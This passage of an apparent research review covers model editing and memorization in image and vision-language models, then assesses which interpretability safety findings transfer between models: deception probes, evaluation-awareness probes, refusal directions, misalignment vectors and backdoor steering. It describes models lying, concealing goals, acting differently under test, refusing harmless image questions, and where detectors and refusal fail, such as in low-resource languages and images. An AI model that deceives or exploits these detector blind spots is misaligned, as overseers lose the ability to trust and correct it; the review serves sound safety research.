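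Tracing gave mixed guidance on where to edit. Like a transformer's MLPs, the gate has most of its effect at the subject's last token, so a researcher looking for Mamba's equivalent of an MLP might well edit W_g. But edits to W_g became abruptly less effective at some middle layers, and editing Wₒ worked best overall. A researcher who chose the signal with the strongest effect at that token would have picked the block's output, and therefore Wₒ.

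Tracing was more helpful about depth. For W_g and Wₒ, the scores fell after about layer 43, shortly before the subject's last token loses its influence on the answer. This comparison again uses averages, and Hase and colleagues found that the averages also match in GPT models. Checking whether the match is just as superficial in Mamba would require repeating their fact-by-fact test there.

### Two ways to edit CLIP's text encoder

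The text encoder in Stable Diffusion looks like a counterexample to Hase and colleagues. Tracing found a single site there, the first self-attention layer, and Basu and colleagues designed an editing method for it called Diff-QuickFix. It changes the matrix W that produces the layer's output. To remove Van Gogh's style, the researcher pairs captions that name him with neutral ones and chooses the W that minimizes

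Σᵢ ‖W·kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ·‖W − W₀‖²

Here kᵢ is the matrix's input at the last subject token of the original caption, vᵢ is its normal output for the neutral caption, and W₀ is the original matrix. A larger λ keeps W closer to W₀. The formula has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second.

Edits to the first self-attention layer worked. In one test, an edit updated the model's answer for the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The images' CLIP-Score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 against the old answer and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 against the new one. The same edits in the other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect, so the layer found by tracing seems to be the right place to intervene.

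However, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, successfully edited the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 in its MLPs, none of which had stood out in the tracing. They adapted ROME to change one MLP, and chose the layer by trying the options on separate validation data. Layer 9 was best for default properties, such as the colour of roses, and layer 7 was best for people's roles and the appearance of objects. The results on new examples were as follows:

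| | Default properties | Roles and appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt shows the new content | 98% | 93% |
| Related prompts show the new content | 88% | 87% |
| Unrelated prompts stay unchanged | 79% | 95% |

The encoder can thus be edited in at least two kinds of component, but tracing found only one. The choice of layer still matters, since edits that changed people's facial expressions worked best in the lower layers, unlike most other edits.

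Diff-QuickFix failed everywhere except in the first layer because it only makes a layer produce what it would normally produce for the neutral caption. By the fifth layer, for example, the residual stream already contains information about Van Gogh from earlier layers, and changing one layer's contribution does not remove it. Arad and colleagues instead search for an MLP output that makes the encoder's final representation of the prompt resemble the target. Such an output can override the information from earlier layers.

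If this explanation is right, edits to the later attention layers failed because they were weak, not because those layers lack influence. Applying ReFACT's search to those layers would test this explanation. The Diff-QuickFix comparison also covered only self-attention layers, so it can't show that the traced layer is a better place to edit than the MLPs.

### LocoEdit

In their 2024 study of newer image generators, Basu and colleagues edited the UNet. They first used a prompt-swapping test, LocoGen, to pick out a few cross-attention layers. Their editing method, LocoEdit, then changed the key and value matrices in those layers so that they responded to "a house in the style of Van Gogh" as they previously had to a prompt without his name.

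LocoEdit removed objects and styles and updated facts in Stable Diffusion v1-5, Stable Diffusion v2-1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. The fact updates worked about equally well in all four models, but removing styles lowered CLIP-Score more in v1-5 and OpenJourney than in v2-1 and SD-XL.

These edits succeeded in cross-attention layers, most of which causal tracing had not identified in the first Stable Diffusion model. LocoGen is probably the better guide to where to edit because its prompt swap does temporarily what LocoEdit does permanently. The GPT experiments are consistent with this explanation, since tracing predicted editing success best when the editing task most resembled tracing.

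LocoEdit failed in DeepFloyd at layers where swapping the prompt with LocoGen had changed the image. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the T5 text encoder's two-way attention, which lets tokens after the subject also carry information about it, while LocoEdit remaps only the subject's last token. LocoGen replaced the whole prompt, so LocoEdit may have targeted the right layers but changed too few tokens. Remapping every token at those layers would test this.

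### MultEdit

Localization also appears to succeed in multimodal models. Tracing in LLaVA identified the early MLPs at words such as "this building", and Basu and colleagues then edited one of these MLPs with MultEdit, a method much like ROME.

The researchers used MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when they rephrased the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. MultEdit did about as well at adding facts about obscure landmarks, and it outperformed two kinds of fine-tuning. Editing the early MLPs worked better than editing middle or late ones.

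Basu and colleagues present these edits as validation of their tracing results. That inference is risky because the GPT experiments show that edits can succeed at layers where tracing finds little. An early MLP that only helps resolve what "this building" refers to could still be a good place to insert an answer, because all the later layers would receive the inserted vector.

The test for side effects is also rather easy to pass. The unrelated questions came from other datasets, but an edit is most likely to affect answers to the same question about a different picture. Suppose an edit makes the model answer "Seattle" to "Which city is this building located in?" when shown the Space Needle. If the MLP's input at "building" depends mostly on the words, the model might also place the Eiffel Tower in Seattle. Asking the same question about other buildings would show whether this happens.

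### Fine-tuning a few blocks of a diffusion transformer

Localization can also determine which parts of a model to fine-tune. Zarei and colleagues tried this in PixArt-α, using their ranking of its 28 blocks. They taught the model to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a few photographs by fine-tuning only nine blocks. They also removed the styles of 30 artists, one at a time, by fine-tuning only five.

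The localized version removed styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It did less damage to other styles and to general image quality, trained 15% to 20% faster, and used about 30% less memory. It also did better at drawing the new subject as the prompt described, for instance as origami.

This is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the ranking found the right blocks, because changing any five blocks instead of 28 saves memory and limits side effects. The evidence would be strong only if the chosen blocks also outperformed five random blocks or the five lowest-ranked ones. *Mechanistic Unlearning* used random controls of this kind for language models.

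### Memorized pictures that pruning did not remove

The strongest evidence that a successful intervention doesn't prove where a behavior is located comes from research on memorization. Given the caption of a picture from its training data, a diffusion model sometimes reproduces that picture almost pixel for pixel. Two groups tried to stop this by finding the responsible weights and setting them to zero, which is called pruning. Both methods look for unusual activity when the model processes the caption. NeMo removes whole neurons from the value layers of cross-attention, while the other method, based on the pruning technique Wanda, removes single weights from the output layers of the UNet's MLPs.

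Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested both methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, drawing on a set of 500 memorized prompts. They also used a smaller set for Stable Diffusion v2.0. After pruning, they gave each model the original caption, and then searched for other text embeddings that might still produce the picture. These are the vectors the UNet receives from the text encoder, and the ones they found need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A picture counted as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts closely matched the original:

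| Share of memorized pictures reproduced | Original caption | Other text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| v1.4, unmodified | 0.98 | – |
| v1.4, NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| v1.4, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| v2.0, unmodified | 1.00 | – |
| v2.0, NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| v2.0, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.53 |

A search with too few limits could make a model draw almost anything, including pictures it never memorized. The researchers therefore limited the search and tested it on pictures the model had not memorized, which it almost never reproduced. The pictures that the search recovered after pruning must therefore have been in the remaining weights, and pruning had mostly broken the link between the caption and the picture.

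Pruning more did not solve the problem. NeMo still failed after several rounds in which it also removed neurons linked to the newly found embeddings. Using Wanda to remove 10% of the weights instead of 1% got rid of the pictures, but it seriously damaged the model's ability to generate anything else.

### Is memorization spread through the whole model?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization is not local. One of their three kinds of evidence is that the text embeddings that produce a given picture are not close together. For one picture, they searched for such embeddings from 100 random starting points. Every search succeeded, and the resulting embeddings remained widely scattered.

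The embeddings also produce different activations inside the UNet. In the layers that NeMo prunes, the activations for 100 embeddings of the same picture differed about as much as those for 100 prompts belonging to *different* memorized pictures. In the layers that Wanda prunes, they differed slightly less.

The pruning methods choose different weights depending on which embedding the researchers give them. For two embeddings of the same picture, Wanda's selections had an intersection over union below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was over 0.8 in all but the first of seven layers, but NeMo often selects nothing in the deeper layers, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo selects most of its neurons, the figure was about 0.6.

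This is good evidence that neither method finds *the* location of a memorized picture, but weaker evidence that no such location exists. The comparison of activations covered only the first denoising step, when the picture has barely begun to form. Many starting points could still lead to a shared set of weights at a later step, and methods based on early activity would miss those weights.

To fix this, the researchers fine-tuned the whole UNet. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that reproduced a memorized picture and trained the model to respond to them with similar but different pictures. Afterwards, the same kind of search recovered only 2% of the pictures in v1.4 and 6% in v2.0, with no loss of image quality. Training against many embeddings may have mattered as much as changing all the weights. Two older fine-tuning methods that work from a single prompt or variations of it left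 97% or more of the pictures recoverable, although their developers had designed them to remove broad concepts. However, fine-tuning through small add-on matrices (LoRA) also failed, which suggests that the extent of the change does matter.

Both models are old and use a UNet. Newer image generators memorize less because their developers remove more duplicates from the training data, and v1.4 is the only model with a large public list of memorized prompts. Nobody can yet run a comparable test on a diffusion transformer. A picture repeated many times in the training data may also be stored differently from a fact or an artist's style.

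### Controlling an output and storing knowledge

A part of a network controls an output if changing that part changes the output. For the purposes of deletion, it stores a piece of knowledge only if changing it leaves no other way to get that knowledge from the model. The cross-attention layers that LocoGen finds in Stable Diffusion control whether Van Gogh's name leads to Van Gogh's style. The model's knowledge of his brushwork may be elsewhere in the UNet, and LocoEdit could leave all of it in place.

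The main tests of Diff-QuickFix, ReFACT, LocoEdit and MultEdit measure control, meaning whether the edited model responds as intended to ordinary prompts and, in some cases, to paraphrases. NeMo and Wanda also did well on the original captions. To test for storage, researchers have to try to recover the old content through other question formats, retraining or a search over text embeddings.

The test a developer needs depends on the goal. A developer who wants to update the name of a president only needs to control the model's answer, and can choose which layer to edit by trial on validation data without knowing where the old name is stored. A developer who has to remove a private photograph from a model before publishing its weights needs to show that the photograph cannot be recovered, and neither a tracing map nor a successful edit shows that.

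## Which safety-relevant claims carry over?

Developers hope to use interpretability to detect when a model lies and to verify that it will refuse dangerous requests. Most of the findings they would rely on come from a few open models, but they usually want to deploy a different model. These findings mostly concern directions in the activations rather than particular heads or MLPs, so they should generalize more easily. Two models could both represent deception along some direction even if they have no components in common.

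### Reading deception from activations

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) introduced a deception probe that several later studies build on. The model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". A linear classifier learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The statement is incomplete, so the classifier can't rely on whether it is true.

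The original tests used Llama 3.3 70B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested the probe and three other lie detectors on 31 open models from nine developers, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions they normally get right, under instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored between 0.64 and 0.95, with a median of 0.84, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

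When a model is prompted to lie, the lie can be detected from its activations, and this claim holds across many model families. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the method also transferred, but the trained probes did not.

The claim held up much less well for a different kind of lie. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One version, for example, translated a user's sentence into French with feminine verb forms, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table shows the median AUROC for three detectors, again trained separately on each model. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, and it doesn't depend on the detector's threshold.

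| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, no longer separated lies from honest answers. A developer who reuses a threshold may therefore get poor results even when the activations contain a usable signal. After Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in how the original study's code set thresholds, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from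 96% to 73.2%.

The second probe detected the same hidden behaviours well (0.85) when a prompt produced them, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. The other two detectors did poorly even on the prompted versions, which suggests they never worked on this type of lie. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained-in lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden information.

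### One probe or several?

Probes also fail to transfer between kinds of deception within one model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The same analysis on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0%, so this finding about probe training held in a second model.

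Across ten test sets, the probe trained with the standard wording had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each test set raised the average to 0.797, although Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results. On one set, where models under pressure lie about facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same set.

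In this study, the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in Gemma and 5.8% in Llama, but the Gemma comparison covered just three layers, all in the middle or upper part of the network.

Changing a probe's training data may also have opposite effects on a model and its successor. When Cooney and colleagues gave the first probe more varied training data, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B but rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B.

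Results from small models may at least overestimate the risk in larger ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied a training scheme in which a lie detector decides which responses go to expensive human reviewers. With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter one. The trends were noisier in Qwen, especially when the detector was set to be less sensitive.

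### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

Developers also want to know whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* used probes on 15 models from four families and reported that this ability grows with model size according to a power law. If so, developers could forecast it for future models.

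*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. The table gives the relative depth of the best probe, its AUROC, and how often the model itself classified the same prompts correctly when asked. Guessing would score 0.5 in the last two columns.

| Model | Depth of best probe | AUROC | Model's own accuracy |
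|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.970 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.560 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.021 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.885 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.304 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.375 | 0.873 | 0.508 |

A developer who took the best layer from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and probed at the same relative depth in the 14-billion one would be at the wrong end of the network. The signal also weakened with size in Gemma. And a strong probe did not mean that the model could use the information: the probe did best on Llama-3.2-1B, which classified the prompts no better than chance. (That model gave a usable answer to only 60% of them.)

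The best probe for Qwen2.5-14B read the word embeddings before any layer had processed them, since a depth of 0.021 corresponds to the first of the model's 48 layers and Manek recorded each layer's input. The probe could therefore distinguish prompts only by the words they contain, and test questions may use different words from real requests. This does not fit Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the difference between test questions and real requests more abstractly and make it available earlier. The label "evaluation awareness" seems too strong for this result, even though the probe beats chance.

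### Refusal across models and languages

The claim that refusal follows a single direction has better support, because researchers have tested it by intervention. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal depended on such a direction in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. The researchers computed a separate direction for each model.

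Within a model, the refusal direction also worked across languages. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. A direction computed from English prompts affected refusal in all of them, and so did directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

A model can be much less safe in some languages than in others even when they share a refusal direction. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The proposed explanation is that the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages than in English, so harmful requests do not reliably trigger refusal.

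Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for language technology. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova strengthened the English refusal direction. Separation is a silhouette score, which is near 1 when harmful and harmless prompts form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

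| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |

The English direction still had a considerable effect in Tajik and Bashkir, but a developer could not rely on it there. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir prompts did not reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. This is unsurprising, because if a model rarely refuses in a language, its activations for harmful and harmless prompts can't differ much in refusal. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The results suggest checking each language separately, even in a model where the English direction works.

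### Where safety training on text fails to cover images

Images cause a more serious version of the same problem. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared how often models refused harmful content in text and in images with the same meaning. These are the refusal rates for one category, pornography:

| Multimodal model | Its language model alone, text | Multimodal model, text | Multimodal model, image |
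|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 18.0% | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 73.0% | 70.6% | 4.2% |

The first two columns are nearly equal, so the refusal mechanism still worked for text after vision was added. However, it hardly responded to images. The study traces this to the layers that activate refusal, where the hidden states of images and texts with the same meaning differ too much for the mechanism to detect that an image is harmful.

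Two other papers link safety failures in vision-language models to the distance between their image and text representations. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) used words for dangerous things to define a region of unsafe concepts in Qwen2-VL, then measured how close visual tokens were to it in each layer. Harmful images that the model refused and those it did not differed little in the early layers, but in deeper layers the visual tokens of the unrefused images moved away from the region. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) compared several open models and found that those with a larger distance between image and text embeddings were less safe. The distance arose when the models first learned to process images, and later fine-tuning did not remove it.

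These results fit how LLaVA recalls facts from pictures, where it seems to recognize the subject only after the early MLPs that retrieve facts have run. Refusal could fail for a similar reason if an image's meaning becomes clear only after the layers that would have triggered a refusal, but none of the three papers tests this directly. Comparing images and texts at the same layer can also make them look more different than they are, since visual tokens at the input often resemble text tokens in the middle layers.

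It is also uncertain how much improving the alignment between images and text would help. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that no linear map can fully align the two, because they contain different information, and predicts that this will remain true of larger models. It acknowledges that partial alignment is likely and that its experiments do not yet show that better alignment reduces failures.

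Safety training can also have too much influence on how a model handles images. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave multimodal models instructions that stressed safety. The models then often declined to answer harmless questions about pictures, although they could answer them without the instructions and their activations still contained the visual information. The instructions shifted the late hidden states towards refusal in all the models, but different architectures represented refusal in substantially different ways. A developer could therefore expect the late shift in a new model but not the same representation of refusal.

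The models in the refusal table are old, and each combines a language model with a separately trained vision encoder. Models that learn from images and text together may do better, as Gemma 3 does at recalling facts from pictures. They are worth testing, but Gemma 3's recall result doesn't show that they refuse harmful images as reliably as harmful text.

### Persona traits and emergent misalignment

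Researchers have found similar directions for aspects of a model's character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automatically generated contrasting prompts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and used them to compute a direction for that trait. The procedure worked in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although each model needed its own vectors, as with refusal. Fine-tuning that strengthened a trait also moved the activations along its direction.

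Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B on different datasets. They could use a direction extracted from one misaligned copy to reduce the bad behaviour in others.

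This is an easy case of object transfer. All the copies started from the same weights, so their coordinates had the same meaning before fine-tuning and probably changed little. It resembles the match between OpenJourney and the version of Stable Diffusion it is based on. A developer could reasonably try one vector on several fine-tuned versions of a model, but the result does not imply that a misalignment vector from Qwen would work in Llama.

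### Steering and probing recurrent models

All these findings come from transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested whether three of the underlying methods also work in Mamba and RWKV. Most of its comparisons pair Mamba-2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset.

The first method, steering, used vectors computed from pairs of multiple-choice answers for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct. Adding the vectors in the middle layers had the most effect in every model. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. RWKV, at 7 billion parameters, responded less strongly than Llama 2 to some vectors but more consistently.

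Steering had little or no effect on refusal in either of the smaller models. Since the transformer gave the same result as Mamba, this does not show that Mamba lacks a refusal direction. Paulo and colleagues had fine-tuned both models on a general chat dataset, which may not have taught them to refuse much.

In recurrent models, researchers can steer the recurrent state as well as the residual stream. Steering the state alone changed behaviour, and steering both worked slightly better than steering either alone. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

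The second method, the tuned lens, reads a prediction of the next token from an intermediate layer. Unlike the logit lens, it first corrects the hidden state *h* with a matrix and an offset learned for that layer:

prediction at layer *l* = LogitLens(Aₗ·h + bₗ)

In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. One difference was that in Mamba's early layers, the lens mostly returned the current token instead of the next one. Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, which explains the difference without appealing to recurrence.

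The third test is the closest to lie detection. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the right answers to hard questions with "Bob". A probe based on the difference between average activations had an AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69.

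Probing also worked well or poorly on the same tasks in both architectures. The first probe scored 0.98 and 0.97 on judging a text's sentiment, but 0.49 and 0.55 on modular addition. Even with "Alice" in the prompt, Mamba's own answers to the addition questions scored only 0.59, slightly better than guessing, so its activations may have contained little information about the right answer.

These methods transferred almost unchanged because they need only a residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV both have. Causal tracing needed more adaptation because it depends on the components inside a layer. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuits, and Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

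### Moving a vector or probe between models

Most of this work repeats a procedure in each model. The alternative is to translate the result. To do so, a researcher runs two models on the same texts and learns a mapping *T* from one model's hidden states to the other's. In the simplest, linear version, *T* minimizes

Σₓ ‖T·h_A(x) − h_B(x)‖²

Here h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the two models' hidden states for text *x*. A steering vector *v* from model A then becomes T·v in model B.

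In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues used learned mappings to transfer steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The transferred vectors changed the larger models' behaviour as intended on two safety tasks: refusing harmful requests and disabling a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by something in the prompt).

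This shows that a suitable mapping can preserve a safety-relevant direction. The practical advantage is limited, because learning the mapping requires activations from the larger model, and a developer who has these can usually compute a new vector there directly. Doing so may need few examples, since Natarajan and colleagues trained each of their probes on about 200 factual statements. Translating a vector is most useful when good examples exist only for the first model, as with a backdoor whose trigger is known in one model but not in the other. But a mapping learned from ordinary text may be least accurate for such rare behaviour.

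Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, avoided learning a mapping by describing each hidden state relative to others. In such a relative representation, the coordinates of a text are its similarities to a fixed set of reference texts:

r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), cos(h(x), h(a₂)), …]

The reference texts a₁, a₂ and so on are the same for every model, so the resulting lists are comparable. Nyoma trained deception probes on one model family and applied them to two others without further training. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.933, which fell to 0.821 when the instructions that produced the lies also changed.

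The result is promising but rests on small models and few facts. Most of the lies came from the same role-playing instructions, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe could do well by recognizing the format. In one model, probes on ordinary activations scored at least 0.965 at every layer, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt were easy to tell apart. The score of 0.821 is better evidence that the probe detects lying, because that test changed the format. The direction also failed as a steering vector. Adding it to honest runs never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the truthful answer.

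Nyoma also proposed a measure with the same definition in every model, the residual rank. It is the share of variation in the hidden states left over after the eight strongest directions, so it is higher when the states are harder to summarize:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the eight largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

Lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers to the same questions in every pair tested, but the scale differed between models. Honest answers averaged 0.198 in Qwen2.5-7B, the same as hallucinations in Phi-3-mini, where honest answers averaged 0.117. A threshold from one model would therefore misclassify answers from the other.

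Cross-model tests can also make a detector appear to work when it doesn't. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) studied detectors that read a model's text rather than its activations. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive responses when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. Any test of a transferred probe therefore needs honest and deceptive examples from the same model.

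### Why do claims of absence transfer worst?

Even for a single model, it is hard to establish safety from a failed search for a deception circuit or a lie detector that flagged nothing. Ruling out a mechanism is harder than finding one because the search must be able to detect every version of it.

Several earlier results show how a search can miss something that exists. Testing only the token position where transformers store repeated sequences would have missed induction in Mamba. A second circuit can do the same job as the one researchers disabled. Diffusion models could still reproduce memorized pictures that pruning had seemed to remove. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations also find partly different features, so a feature may be missing from one of them by chance.

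The value of a negative result depends on how often the method would have succeeded, and that rate does not transfer. In an invented example, one model in ten conceals a goal. A detector clears 90% of honest models and catches 72% of deceptive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81. If it stays silent, the probability that the model conceals a goal is

(0.10 × 0.28) / (0.10 × 0.28 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 3.3%

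If the detector catches only 40% of deceptive models of a new kind, its balanced accuracy falls to 0.65. A model it doesn't flag then has a 6.9% probability of being deceptive, not much below the original 10%. The earlier accuracy matches the "did you lie?" probe's median on prompted lies, and 0.65 matches its median on trained-in lies. A developer who knew only the accuracy on prompted lies would be too reassured when the detector didn't flag a model.

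Measuring the catch rate is difficult too, because it requires models that are known to lie. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and, for most of them, found little evidence that the models represented the truth they were supposed to be hiding. A model may have just learned to give false answers, so if a detector misses one, it is unclear whether the detector failed or there was no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other tests.

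Even a perfect lie detector would miss some concealment. Anthropic points out on its Alignment Science Blog that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

A mechanism's absence from one model is also poor evidence that the next model lacks it, because new training can add it. The most a developer can do is narrow the claim and test the search method, for example by training a known hidden behaviour into a copy of the model and measuring how often the method finds it. Others can evaluate a claim such as "This probe found no lies on these prompts, and it detected 80% of the lies we planted", but the claim applies only to that model and to lies similar to the planted ones.

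### What to assume about a new model

In the table, a quick check means computing a direction or training a probe in the new model from a few hundred examples, then testing it on separate ones. Re-deriving a claim means repeating the whole investigation in the new model, including the tests that could prove the claim wrong.

| Claim | Best evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies are readable from a language model's activations | 31 models from nine developers (Cooney and colleagues) | May be assumed | The probe beat chance in every model, though accuracy varied widely |
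| A probe's best layer, training recipe or threshold is the same | Manek; Cooney and colleagues | Re-derive | The best layer moved from one end of the network to the other within a family, and thresholds failed within a model |
| A probe catches lies that training produced | Two related Qwen models (Cooney and colleagues) | Re-derive | Accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, and no other family has been tested this way |
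| Refusal of text follows a direction | Four transformer families (Wang and colleagues) | Check cheaply | Interventions agree across families, but each model has its own direction |
| The refusal direction works in another language | 17 languages (Wang and colleagues; Ivanova) | Check cheaply, for each language | It works well where the model already refuses and only partly elsewhere |
| Refusal of harmful text extends to images | Three older multimodal models | Re-derive | Refusal nearly disappeared for images in all three |
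| A persona or misalignment direction works in another fine-tuned version of the same model | Copies of Qwen2.5-14B (Soligo and colleagues) | Check cheaply | The versions share their original weights, but fine-tuning can change what a direction does |
| Steering, the tuned lens and probes work in a recurrent language model | Mamba and RWKV (Paulo and colleagues) | The method may be assumed; check its strength cheaply | The methods need only a residual stream, but some steering effects were weaker |
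| A translated vector or probe works in another model family | Oozeer and colleagues; Nyoma | Re-derive, or test as thoroughly as a new one | The evidence is limited, and a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt format or the model |
| A model has no deception mechanism | No cross-model evidence | Re-derive, and state the limits of the search | The result depends on a catch rate that changes with the model and the type of lie |
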